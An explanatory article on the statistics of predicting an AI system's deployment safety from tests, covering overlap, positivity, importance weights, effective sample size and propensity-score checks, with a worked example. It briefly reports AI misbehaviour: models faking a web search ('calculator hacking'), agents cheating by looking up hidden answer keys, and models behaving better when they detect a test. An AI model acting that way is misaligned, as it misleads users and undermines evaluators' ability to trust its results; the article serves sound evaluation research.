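# When can tests of an AI system predict its safety in a hypothetical deployment? Overlap, positivity and missing support

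## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system for a deployment that has not happened?

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually wants to know how often the system will fail in use. Its evidence comes from other conditions, such as a set of test questions, the records of an older model, or perhaps a trial with a few hundred users. Evaluating a system for a hypothetical deployment means using such evidence to estimate what would happen with a combination of model, users and tools that nobody has yet observed. How reliable the estimate is depends heavily on whether the test included the situations that the deployment would produce. Statisticians discuss this condition under the names overlap, positivity and common support, and they worked out most of the theory for medicine, surveys and economics.

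This is part of the wider problem of external validity. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) describe external validity as the question of whether evidence extends to the populations, circumstances, periods and workflows in which a system will operate. Their example is software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Good results against specialists' readings support the claim that the software detects the disease in such photographs. The further claim that a particular clinic should let it guide referrals needs evidence from that setting.

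### The quantity sought

Suppose a company released model X to its ordinary subscribers next month, with web search switched on. How many responses in every 100,000 would contain dangerous medical advice? This question has a numerical answer, even though nobody knows it yet, because it specifies what counts as a failure and what counts as a case, as well as the model, users, tools and period. "Is the model safe?" has no numerical answer because it leaves out most of these details.

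*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses a quantity of this kind, r_c(X), which is the prevalence of misbehaviour of type c when model X is in deployment. One type is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Its measured rate in GPT-5.4's traffic was 35.2 per 100,000. That traffic excluded business accounts, outside software that calls the model directly, and conversations with file attachments, and another AI model did the grading. For many types of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues also found more variation within the life of one model than between that model and the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions complicate the comparison.

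Nobody can observe r_c(X) before release, and nobody ever will if the company decides against release. The quantity is therefore counterfactual. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the basic difficulty of causal inference. Once someone takes an action, we can observe only the outcome of that action and must infer the outcomes of the alternatives.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a Microsoft paper on advertising in the Bing search engine, begins with the designer's practical question of how the system will perform if a new model replaces the old one. It then replaces that question with one about the past, which is how the system would have performed if the new model had been in place while the data were collected. Recorded data can help answer the question about the past. Using that answer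 to predict next month's performance also requires assuming that next month's users and conditions will resemble the recorded ones.

An experiment that gives the new model to a random share of users could answer the question. Bottou and colleagues found such experiments expensive and slow, typically taking a couple of months each. Williams and colleagues raise a more serious objection for safety tests of models that act through tools, which is that a trial on live systems could itself cause the data leaks or damage that the evaluators wanted to forecast.

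AI evaluators have an advantage over medical researchers, who cannot take a patient through the same illness twice with different treatments. Evaluators can give a language model the same prompt repeatedly, and they can give a new model the prompts that an old one received. So they can often observe the model's part of the counterfactual directly, though usually not what users would have typed next or what a bank's server would have returned.

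### Three gaps between test and deployment

One exchange with an AI system runs in order. An input x arrives, the model produces a response a, and the environment reacts with some result e: a tool returns data, the interface shows or hides something, the user complains or acts on the advice. The probability of the whole exchange in the test is a product of three factors,

p(x, a, e) = p(x) · p(a | x) · p(e | x, a),

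where the bar means "given". The same product with q in place of p describes the planned deployment. Here p is the test distribution, the mix of inputs, responses and environments from which the evaluators drew their data, and q is the target distribution, the mix that the deployment would produce. Each factor can differ between the two.

Test inputs can differ from deployment inputs because test authors write exam-like questions or pick prompts that have caused trouble before, while the public asks for recipes and help with homework.

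A gap in responses opens when the data come from a different model. The logging model produced the existing records, and the candidate model is the one the company is considering releasing. If the logging model always explained the refund policy and the candidate issues refunds, the records don't include what happens after a model issues a refund. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one model or decision rule would perform from data that another produced. Evaluators can close part of this gap by running the candidate on the old inputs. In replay, for example, the candidate writes the next response in a real past conversation.

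The environment is the hardest of the three to specify because it includes people who adapt. If an advertising engine shows too many irrelevant advertisements, users learn to ignore them, and the effect takes weeks to appear. Bottou and colleagues therefore ask their counterfactual question on the condition that the model changes "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They call this an isolation assumption, concede that it holds only up to a point, and recommend tracking separate measures of user and advertiser satisfaction to see when it starts to fail. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method generates one new response per conversation, so it may miss how users and the model adjust to each other over several turns.

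When the exchange is written as a product, factors that are identical in test and deployment cancel when the evaluator compares q with p, so the evaluator needs to correct only the factors that differ.

### An example in numbers

In an invented example, evaluators ran 10,000 test prompts on an assistant and counted 15 failures, a raw rate of 0.15%. Of those prompts, 9,500 were general chat and 500 were medical questions. The company now plans to release the same model in a product where 45% of requests would be chat, 45% would be medical, and 10% would ask the assistant to make payments through a tool. The test included no payment requests and no payment tool.

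| Situation | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test (p) | Share of deployment (q) | Weight (q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 9,500 | 10 | 0.105% | 95% | 45% | 0.47 |
| Medical | 500 | 5 | 1% | 5% | 45% | 9 |
| Payments | 0 | none observed | unknown | 0% | 10% | undefined |

The support of a distribution is the set of situations that have probability above zero under it. In symbols, supp(p) = {x : p(x) > 0}, where x now stands for a situation of any kind. The test's support consists of chat and medical situations, and the deployment's support also includes payments.

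Overlap is the degree to which the test and the deployment give probability to the same situations. One simple measure is the sum, over all situations, of the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Here the sum is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.50. It would be 0 if the two mixes had no situations in common and 1 if they were identical.

Positivity is the condition that every situation possible in the deployment has some probability in the test, that is, p(x) > 0 whenever q(x) > 0. Medical prompts satisfy it even though they make up only 5% of the test, while payments violate it. Many authors use "overlap" and "positivity" interchangeably, but a test can satisfy positivity and still have overlap so poor that its results are nearly useless.

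In medicine the condition concerns treatments. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, state it as the requirement that every combination of confounding variables (patient traits that affect both the treatment and the outcome) occurring in the population has a non-zero probability of the action under study. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption*, give its other name, the assumption of experimental treatment assignment. The formal version in Zivich and colleagues is slightly stricter, because the probability must stay above some small floor ε. For example, doctors occasionally give penicillin to allergic patients by mistake, so the probability is not strictly zero, but a handful of accidents would be a poor basis for estimating the drug's effect on allergic patients.

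### Impossible or merely absent

A cell in a table of results can be empty for two reasons, which call for different remedies. In a structural violation, the test process cannot produce the situation at all. The payments row is an example, because the test has no payment tool and another million prompts from the same source would still leave the row empty. In a practical violation, the process can produce the situation, but the sample contains few cases or none. For example, the 500 medical prompts might include no question about doses for infants, even though the pool they came from has some. A larger sample from that pool would eventually include some.

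An evaluator cannot tell from the table alone which kind of violation it shows. Zivich and colleagues demonstrate this with a small data set in which all 15 people with a certain combination of traits took the action under study. The data fit a population in which such people have no chance of going without the action, but also one in which each of them has a 1% chance. In the second population, the probability that all 15 would take the action is still about 0.86 (0.99^15). An evaluator can decide between the two only by knowing how the data arose. The evaluators of the invented assistant know this for payments, because they know which tools they connected.

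Zivich and colleagues link the two kinds of violation to different failures. A structural violation is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data from the same process would not determine the answer. A practical violation is a failure of estimability, meaning that the answer could be determined in principle, but not from this sample alone. Researchers can then collect more data or use a statistical model to extend results from neighbouring cases, which requires assuming that the model is right. *Three routes to one answer* (Karim, 2026), a tutorial for applied researchers, explains that where one of the groups under comparison is missing, any reported number is extrapolated from a model, because no estimator can supply the missing comparison.

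### Reweighting

An average over a mix of cases depends on the mix as well as on performance. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a study of kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded for 78% of 350 patients and a less invasive procedure for 83% of another 350. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who tend to do well with either treatment. Applying each treatment's success rates for small and large stones to the combined mix of all 700 patients reverses the totals, to about 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure.

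The same correction works on test results. The importance weight of an observation is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the test distribution, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Multiplying each test result by its weight turns an average over the test mix into an average over the deployment mix, because p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = q(x). This requires positivity because if p(x) is zero, the weight is undefined and there is no test result to multiply.

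In the example, each chat prompt gets a weight of about 0.47 and each medical prompt a weight of 9. The ten chat failures then count as 4.7 and the five medical failures as 45, for a total of 49.7. Dividing this by 9,000, the total weight of all 10,000 prompts, gives an estimated failure rate of about 0.55% for the 90% of the deployment that the test covered, more than three times the raw rate.

Dividing by 10,000 instead gives 0.50%. Reporting 0.50% as the failure rate for the whole deployment assumes that payments never fail, while reporting 0.55% assumes that they fail exactly as often as everything else. The data contain no information about payments, so they give no reason to prefer either figure. They can only be used to bound the rate for the whole deployment, with a range wide enough to allow for every possible payment failure rate.

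The 0.55% estimate is imprecise because five medical failures account for nine-tenths of it. A sixth would have raised the estimate to 0.65%, while an eleventh chat failure would hardly have changed it. Statisticians express this loss of precision as a smaller effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative. The floor ε in the definition of positivity limits the loss, because a situation with probability at least ε in the test cannot have a weight above 1/ε.

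### The same behaviour in the same situation

Besides positivity, the reweighted figure relies on the assumption that the 1% failure rate on medical prompts in the test also holds for medical prompts in the deployment. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, state both assumptions for language models. Positivity requires that the deployment mix Q include only types of question that the benchmark mix P also includes. The second assumption is that the joint distribution in deployment factors as Q(z) · P(y | z), where z is the type of question and y is whether the model answered correctly. The model's behaviour within each type must therefore stay the same even if the mix of types changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

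This assumption can easily fail. Suppose that 400 of the 500 medical test prompts were textbook questions, with one failure (0.25%), and 100 were patients describing their own symptoms, with four failures (4%). If four-fifths of medical requests in the deployment come from patients describing symptoms, the medical failure rate rises to 3.25% and the rate for the tested 90% rises to about 1.7%, three times the reweighted estimate. Chat and medical prompts both had support in the test, but the category "medical" was too coarse. The assumption can also fail when the wording of the prompts stays the same, for instance if the model detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently.

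Finer categories are the obvious solution, but they reduce overlap. If evaluators divide medical prompts by topic, the user's age and the language of the question, many of the resulting cells will be empty. If they treat the exact text of each prompt as the situation, almost nothing in the deployment will have occurred in the test. Zivich and colleagues note that a single continuous variable, such as exact age, is enough to leave gaps that no increase in sample size will fill. Evaluators therefore have to choose categories coarse enough to contain data and fine enough that behaviour within each one carries over. Making them too coarse is the more dangerous mistake, because evaluators can at least see an empty cell. Karim makes the corresponding point about causal studies, where positivity is the only one of the three standard assumptions that the data can even partly check.

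### From surveys to language models

Weighting of this kind began with surveys. In 1952 the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published a method for samples in which some people were more likely to be selected than others, so that a household with a 1-in-100 chance of entering the sample counts for 100 households. Researchers in causal inference, which grew from Donald Rubin's work on potential outcomes in the 1970s and later from Judea Pearl's causal graphs, applied the same idea to treatments, giving more weight to patients who were less likely to receive the treatment they got. Machine learning researchers adopted it for covariate shift and off-policy evaluation, and Bottou and colleagues tested it at scale on Bing. For five weeks, over 22 million result pages, the search engine randomly varied the score that an advertisement needed for a prominent position. They used those records to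 estimate the results of other settings, and the estimates closely matched a separate stream of traffic with the threshold about 18% lower. The uncertainty grew sharply for settings outside the range of the random variation. Researchers applied these methods to language models only later. Williams and colleagues cite the Bing work as the precedent for treating a change of model as a counterfactual intervention. They limit their forecasts to the kind of traffic they sampled and caution that these may not hold for a model that gains substantially new abilities to act, which would rule out the payments row.

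## Which safety claims need overlap, and how much?

Safety claims differ in how closely the test has to match the deployment, so the same set of prompts can be excellent evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another. Because the test in the running example included no payment requests, it cannot provide a failure rate for a deployment that has them. But if a tester connected a payment tool and the assistant sent money to the wrong account even once, that would be enough to show that it can fail at payments.

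### Showing that a failure is possible

A single verified case proves that a model can fail in a certain way, however odd the prompt that produced it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a test result as evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is capable of the failure, divided by the probability if it is not. If a test procedure raises false alarms 1% of the time, a reproduced failure has a ratio of about 100. A clean result has a ratio close to 1 when the failure is rare, because a model capable of it would usually pass too.

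Overlap matters here only for deciding whether a failure is relevant to the deployment. A failure that depends on a tool the product will never have lies outside the deployment's support, and the company can reasonably set it aside. If the deployment could produce the situation that triggers the failure even once in a million requests, the failure is relevant, and a severe one may justify a fix before anyone knows how often it will occur.

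This is why evaluators use stress tests, in which they choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. If one request in a million would trigger a dangerous answer, a representative sample of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such request. Red teams, groups assigned to attack a system, can search for these requests directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their ability to adapt to the system being tested as a key advantage over fixed benchmarks. It also warns that results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. This variation hardly matters when a red team finds a failure that other people can reproduce, but it makes the result hard to interpret when the team finds nothing.

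Stress-test prompts look very different from everyday traffic. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This difference isn't necessarily a flaw, because the queries came from ordinary users and the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

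### Showing that one model is safer than another

Even when two models are tested on the same prompts, which one looks safer can depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose a rival assistant took the 10,000-prompt test and had 5 chat failures and 7 medical ones. Its total of 12 is lower than the first assistant's 15, so it looks safer on the test mix. But in a deployment with equal amounts of chat and medical questions, its failure rate would be about 0.73%, compared with 0.55% for the first assistant. If one model had failed less often in both categories, it would be safer under any mix of the two. When each model does better in one category, the comparison depends on the deployment mix, just as an estimate of either model's overall failure rate does.

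The difference between 5 and 7 failures is also too small to tell the models apart, because it could be due to chance. Kaur calculates that an 80% probability of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the probability is 23%.

Much published evidence about relative safety consists of attack success rates, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that each such rate estimates a quantity defined by a criterion of success, a distribution over the attackers' goals, and the conditions of the attack. Two rates support "A is safer than B" only if the underlying quantities are comparable and the tests measure them validly. In their analogy, comparing mismatched rates is like comparing one treatment's two-year survival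 rate with another's three-year rate. For instance, some tests allow one attempt per attack, while others keep the best of many. An attack that works on 5% of attempts will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts 64% of the time, so the same model could have a 5% rate on one test and a 64% rate on another.

Williams and colleagues checked how well a stress test, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", predicts changes between models. The test consists of real user prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. Among misbehaviours whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the same categories. A plausible reason is that prompts picked for the weaknesses of older models are a poor guide to where a new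 model has become better or worse.

### Estimating a rate or setting a ceiling

A failure rate depends on the mix of situations tested. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on this benchmark, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security start-up Gray Swan tested the same model on 25 scenarios of its own and found a rate of 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, but four OpenAI models did better on Gray Swan's test. The two tests may not have included the same OpenAI models, however. Both figures may be accurate for their own scenarios, but neither estimates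 how often the model cheats in an ordinary week of office work, because nobody has established how often such work presents opportunities to cheat.

Stress tests are poor evidence about rates for the same reason. Evaluators could correct for the skew by reweighting the results to match the deployment mix, but only if they knew how large the skew was. For a prompt that a red-teamer invented, nobody can say how many users in a million would write something similar. To estimate rates from the Challenging Prompts, Williams and colleagues had to fit a curve relating earlier models' scores to their failure rates in real use, which only a company with several past deployments can do. Even then, replay gave the better estimate in six of nine categories.

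A ceiling ("failures stay below 1%") is easier to support for the test mix. Kaur gives the standard calculation: no failures in 520 independent prompts puts the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The same result implies no ceiling for the deployment unless the evaluator adds an assumption connecting the two mixes, because all the failures might occur in situations that are common in the deployment but almost absent from the test.

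A limit on the importance weights is one such assumption. If f(x) is the failure rate in situation x, and no situation is more than W times as common in the deployment as in the test, then

Σ q(x) f(x) = Σ w(x) p(x) f(x) ≤ W · Σ p(x) f(x),

so the deployment's failure rate is at most W times the test's. With W = 10, the ceiling of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. That is crude, but it requires one number where a rate estimate requires every weight. Only situations in which the model fails contribute to these sums, which gives stress tests a second use. If a stress test includes every failure-prone situation at least as often as the deployment does, the test's failure rate is itself a ceiling for the deployment. The hard part is being sure about "every", and ceilings on very rare failures need far more prompts than most evaluators can run.

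### What weak overlap costs

When an evaluator does know the weights, poor overlap shows up as lost precision, and the loss follows from a short calculation. The tested 90% of the deployment is half chat and half medical. Relative to that part alone, a chat prompt has a weight of 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53 and a medical prompt a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10. (The earlier weights of 0.47 and 9 were relative to the whole deployment. Their ratio is the same, so the estimate is still 0.55%.)

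On this scale the weights average 1 over the test, because Σ p(x) w(x) = Σ q(x) = 1. The chi-squared divergence measures the distance between the two mixes as the average squared gap between the weights and 1:

χ²(q‖p) = Σ p(x) (w(x) − 1)² = Σ p(x) w(x)² − 2 + 1 = Σ p(x) w(x)² − 1.

The mean squared weight is therefore 1 + χ².

Now suppose that every test result has the same variance σ². The weighted average of n results has variance σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², and a plain average of m results has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². This m is the effective sample size. Since the weights average about 1, it comes to roughly

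ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²),

the relation that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives in much the same way. In the example the mean squared weight is 0.95 × 0.53² + 0.05 × 10² ≈ 5.26, and 10,000/5.26 is 1,900. The mismatch has cost the evaluators four-fifths of their sample.

The loss grows quickly as medical prompts become scarcer in a test of the same size:

| Medical prompts among 10,000 | Weight of each | ESS |
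|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 6,400 |
| 500 | 10 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 50 | about 400 |
| 10 | 500 | 40 |

All five tests satisfy positivity. The last would be useless for estimating a failure rate below 1%.

Even 1,900 is flattering. The ESS depends only on the weights, so it is the same whatever outcome the evaluator wants to estimate, and *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) cautions that it cannot fully describe the accuracy of any particular estimate. Here the medical results have both the large weights and the higher failure rate, so the assumption of equal variance fails. With the actual variances, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,100 prompts drawn directly from the deployment mix, among which one would expect six failures. (An ESS computed from a sample can also be misleadingly high when the situations with the largest weights never came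 up.)

The estimate depends mostly on five failures in 500 medical prompts, which are compatible with a true medical failure rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3% (exact 95% interval). Even if the chat rate were known perfectly, the combined rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. Adding 500 medical prompts would narrow this range almost as much as doubling the entire test with 10,000 more prompts in the old proportions.

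### When many small differences add up

With two categories, an evaluator can see where overlap is poor and fill the gap. But real prompts differ in many ways at once, and small differences multiply. Suppose each prompt has 100 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a typing error or mentions a person's age, and each feature is present in 50% of test prompts and 70% of deployment prompts. No single feature would alarm an evaluator, but a typical deployment prompt has about 70 of them, and only about 4 in 100,000 test prompts have at least 70. The mean squared weight is 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, so by the ESS formula, 2.8 million test prompts would provide about as much information as one deployment prompt.

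That figure is too pessimistic, because a few enormous and extremely improbable weights dominate the mean square. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a more accurate scale. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log w(x),

which is the average natural logarithm of the weight among situations drawn from the deployment. It is zero when the two mixes are identical and infinite when positivity fails. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sample of about exp(D) is both sufficient and necessary for an accurate weighted estimate. In the 100-feature example D is 8.2 and exp(D) is about 3,700. With 200 such features D doubles, and the required sample rises to about 14 million.

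The main condition is that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average D for most deployment situations. If it typically varies by s, the theorem determines the required sample only to within a factor of roughly exp(s) in either direction. In the 100-feature example, s is about 3.9, so the requirement could be nearly 50 times 3,700, or about 180,000. The condition tends to hold when many small, independent differences add up, because s then grows more slowly than D. It fails in the chat and medical example, where half the deployment has a weight of 0.53 and half has a weight of 10. There exp(D) is only 2.3, and evaluators can't use it to estimate how many prompts they need.

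"Necessary" also has a restricted meaning. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved necessity only for the outcome that is hardest to estimate, which is a constant equal to 1. If the sample is too small, the weighted average of that constant will probably be well below 1, because the test has missed the situations that make up most of the deployment. A particular failure may be easier to estimate if it happens mostly in situations that the test covers well.

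Failures are usually rare, and an error of half a percentage point is almost as large as a failure rate of 0.55%. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore measure accuracy relative to the true rate and replace q in the divergence with the mix of situations in which failures occur in the deployment. If the observed failure rates are accurate, this gives a threshold of about 1,400 prompts for the running example, and the 10,000 available are about seven times that many.

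Their bounds do not settle what happens near the threshold, so they leave open whether seven times is enough. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that, over a series of ever larger or harder problems, the estimate converges on the true rate, in relative terms, if and only if a typical single failure's share of the total shrinks to zero. This condition sets no cut-off for a finite sample, but the share is easy to calculate. In the running example, one medical failure contributes 18% of the estimate, which is far from negligible.

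### Recording more features

Strict overlap is the stronger form of positivity that many statistical methods require. If equal numbers of test and deployment records are pooled, and e(x) is the probability that a record with features x came from the deployment, strict overlap requires η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. With η = 0.1, every weight must lie between 1/9 and 9. Evaluators who only want to apply test results to the deployment need just the upper limit, because situations that are common in the test but rare in the deployment waste testing effort but don't produce large weights.

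*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that strict overlap, though it is a condition on individual records, severely limits how far two whole populations can differ. The paper compares treated and untreated patients, but the same mathematics applies to test and deployment. Under strict overlap, the chi-squared and KL divergences have upper limits that depend on η and the sizes of the two groups, however many features the researchers record. Divergence accumulates across features, so the more features there are, the less each can contribute on average. With η = 0.1 and 100 independent yes-or-no features, a feature's frequency can differ between test and deployment by at most about 13 percentage points on average. With 10,000 features, the limit is 1.3 points. If each feature appears in 50% of test prompts and 70% of deployment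 prompts, seven features are enough to violate strict overlap, because a prompt with all seven has a weight of 1.4⁷ ≈ 10.5.

These limits loosen when features are strongly correlated, and the features of a text are correlated because a prompt's topic largely determines its vocabulary. Still, *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, describes violations and near-violations of overlap as practically unavoidable in large applications with many recorded features.

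Recording fewer features would improve overlap, but it would make it less plausible to assume that the system behaves the same way in test and deployment situations whose recorded features match. The corresponding assumption in causal studies is unconfoundedness, which means that treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded traits. D'Amour and colleagues point out that the extra traits that support this assumption also weaken overlap, because they make it easier to predict who received the treatment.

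The medical prompts show the trade-off, since the coarser estimate was more precise but badly wrong. Separating textbook questions from patients' descriptions of their own symptoms raised the estimated failure rate to about 1.7%, but it also raised the largest weight from 10 to 40 and cut the ESS from 1,900 to about 600.

D'Amour and colleagues describe several ways to handle poor overlap, each of which requires an assumption or a concession. Evaluators may assume that the test and the deployment differ only through a few features, or that failures depend on only a few, so that overlap in those few is enough. They may also trim the data, discarding the regions with poor overlap and estimating a rate for the rest. The result then no longer describes the whole deployment, and trimming may leave very little data. The share of the pooled test and deployment records that can meet a floor of η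 is at most ε/η, where ε is the error rate of the best possible classifier for telling test records from deployment records.

Williams and colleagues used an AI model to detect tests. It correctly classified at least 98.9% of records from each group of traditional evaluations, and misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Its error rate on an equal mix of the two would be about 3%. At η = 0.1, the limit above means that no more than about a third of the records in the mix could have adequate overlap.

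The detector seems to have relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file with a certain name. D'Amour and colleagues suggest removing information that separates the two groups, provided that the assumption of equal behaviour still holds without it. Evaluators could therefore ignore format if it had no effect on how the model behaves. But if the model uses format to recognise a test, and behaves better as a result, format is one of the most important features to keep.

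## Which checks reveal missing support, and what do they miss?

An effective sample size of 1,900 does not reveal that the running example has no data on payments. It would stay at 1,900 even if payments made up 90% of the deployment. No test prompt represents a payment request, so a larger payment share only shrinks the weights of the chat and medical prompts by the same factor, which cancels in the formula (Σw)²/Σw². The table shows this for deployments with equal numbers of chat and medical requests.

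| Payments' share of deployment | Weight of a chat prompt | Weight of a medical prompt | ESS | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53 | 10 | 1,900 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 9 | 1,900 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 5 | 1,900 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1 | 1,900 | 0.1 |

### Checks on the weights

The mean weight does change when support is missing. Its expected value is the sum of p(x) · q(x)/p(x) over all situations with p(x) > 0, which simplifies to the sum of q(x) over those situations. This is the share of the deployment that the test can produce. The share is 1 under positivity, but here it is 0.9 because the test cannot produce the payments, which make up the other 0.1.

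Epidemiologists similarly take a mean weight of 1 as a sign that they have modelled the probabilities of treatment correctly in studies that follow patients over time. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) credits this check to Cole and Hernán (2008).

Evaluators can easily lose this signal. Many rescale their weights to average 1, which has the same effect as dividing by 9,000 instead of 10,000 in the 0.55% estimate. Others calculate the deployment mix over only the categories in the test, which also forces the mean to 1. Sampling noise can also hide small gaps. If the 10,000 prompts were a random draw from a pool with known proportions, the mean weight would have a standard error of about 0.02. A mean of 0.9 would stand out, but if payments were only 1% of the deployment, evaluators couldn't tell the resulting 0.99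 from 1. A low mean can also come from a practical violation instead of a structural one.

Another check, covariate balance, compares the average of each recorded feature in the reweighted test with its average in the deployment. If the weights are right, the two averages should match for every feature. The usual measure is the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the square root of the average of the feature's two variances. Researchers commonly accept values below 0.25, or below 0.10 if they are strict. Spear and colleagues point out that these limits came from experiments and were not derived from theory.

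In the running example, payments are 10% of the deployment and 0% of the reweighted test, a standardised difference of 0.47, so the check flags the gap. But the check can miss rare categories. A category absent from the test passes the 0.25 limit if it makes up less than about 3% of the deployment, and the 0.10 limit if it makes up less than about 0.5%. Many situations that safety evaluators worry about are rarer than that.

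Evaluators also look at the largest weights, because a few of them can determine the whole estimate. In the example, 5% of the prompts have half the total weight. The Pareto k statistic measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. To calculate it, an evaluator fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. The fitted shape parameter is k, and a higher k means a heavier tail. When k is 0.5 or more, the variance of the weights is infinite. Aki Vehtari and colleagues, who developed the statistic, found that estimates usually remain usable up to about 0.7, which became the usual cut-off. Above it, the sample needed for reasonable accuracy becomes impractically large. Like the ESS, k depends only on the weights of prompts in the sample, so it can be low however much support is missing.

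### Telling test records from deployment records

So far the evaluators have known p(x) and q(x). For real prompts they rarely do, but they can estimate the ratio by training a classifier. They pool N_p test records with N_q deployment records and train the classifier to predict where each record came from. For a record with features x, a perfect classifier would give the probability

e(x) = N_q · q(x) / (N_q · q(x) + N_p · p(x)).

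Dividing by 1 − e(x) gives the odds, and the denominators cancel:

e(x) / (1 − e(x)) = (N_q / N_p) · q(x)/p(x).

The importance weight is therefore the odds multiplied by N_p/N_q. With equal numbers of records, a chat request in the running example scores 0.32, a medical request 0.9 and a payment request 1, so the odds are 0.47, 9 and infinity. The first two match the weights in the first table, where the payment weight is undefined.

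The classifier's overall error rate also puts an upper limit on the overlap. With equal numbers of records from each set, the lowest achievable error is half the overlap, Σ min(p, q)/2. Overlap in the example is 0.50, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong 25% of the time. OpenAI's test detector has an error of about 3%, which implies an overlap of at most about 0.07 between traditional evaluations and real conversations. An error near 50% is weaker evidence, because it could mean that the two sets are alike or that the classifier is poor. Scores close to 1 are also hard to use as weights, because a change from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the weight from 99 to 999.

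Researchers in causal inference usually plot the distribution of scores separately for treated and untreated people. In their studies, e(x) is the propensity score, the probability that a person with traits x receives the treatment. Karim gives an example with good overlap, a study of weight change in 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit. The two curves nearly coincide, and the scores run from 0.044 to 0.759. When overlap is poor, one group's scores cluster near 0 or 1, where the other group is almost absent. Karim recommends reporting the plot, the share of people outside a window chosen in advance, and the rule for handling them. The window in this example is 0.025 to 0.975, which caps the weights at 40, and nobody falls outside it.

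Karim calls even a good plot reassuring but not conclusive, because a single score cannot show that every combination of traits contains both groups. A bad plot isn't conclusive either, because it can result from chance or from a classifier that has memorised its training records.

The best-known rule discards everyone with a score outside 0.1 to 0.9. It comes from *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009), and an earlier version, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), gives the reasoning. In a comparison of treated and untreated people, those with score e contribute variance in proportion to 1/(e(1 − e)), which is 4 at a score of 0.5, about 11 at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 101 at 0.01 or 0.99. Dropping people with extreme scores can therefore make an estimate more precise even though it shrinks the sample. The cut-off that minimises the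 variance depends on the data, but 0.1 comes close for a wide range of distributions.

Like any trimming, this method has the drawback of changing the question, as the 2006 title indicates. In a well-known data set on job training, it discards 2,363 of 2,675 people, which reduces the variance by a factor of about 160,000.

Discarding requests this way can lose too much for a safety evaluation. In the running example, the rule discards payments and narrowly keeps medical requests, whose score of exactly 0.9 is at the cutoff. With payments removed, medical requests make up half of the remaining deployment and their score rises to 0.91. Applying the rule again would discard them too, leaving only general chat, with a precise failure rate of 0.1%. As with strict overlap, evaluators need only the upper limit on the score.

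*Testing limited overlap* replaces the rule of thumb with a formal statistical test that accounts for the scores being estimated. Researchers can also use the test to check whether a trimmed group satisfies the overlap condition.

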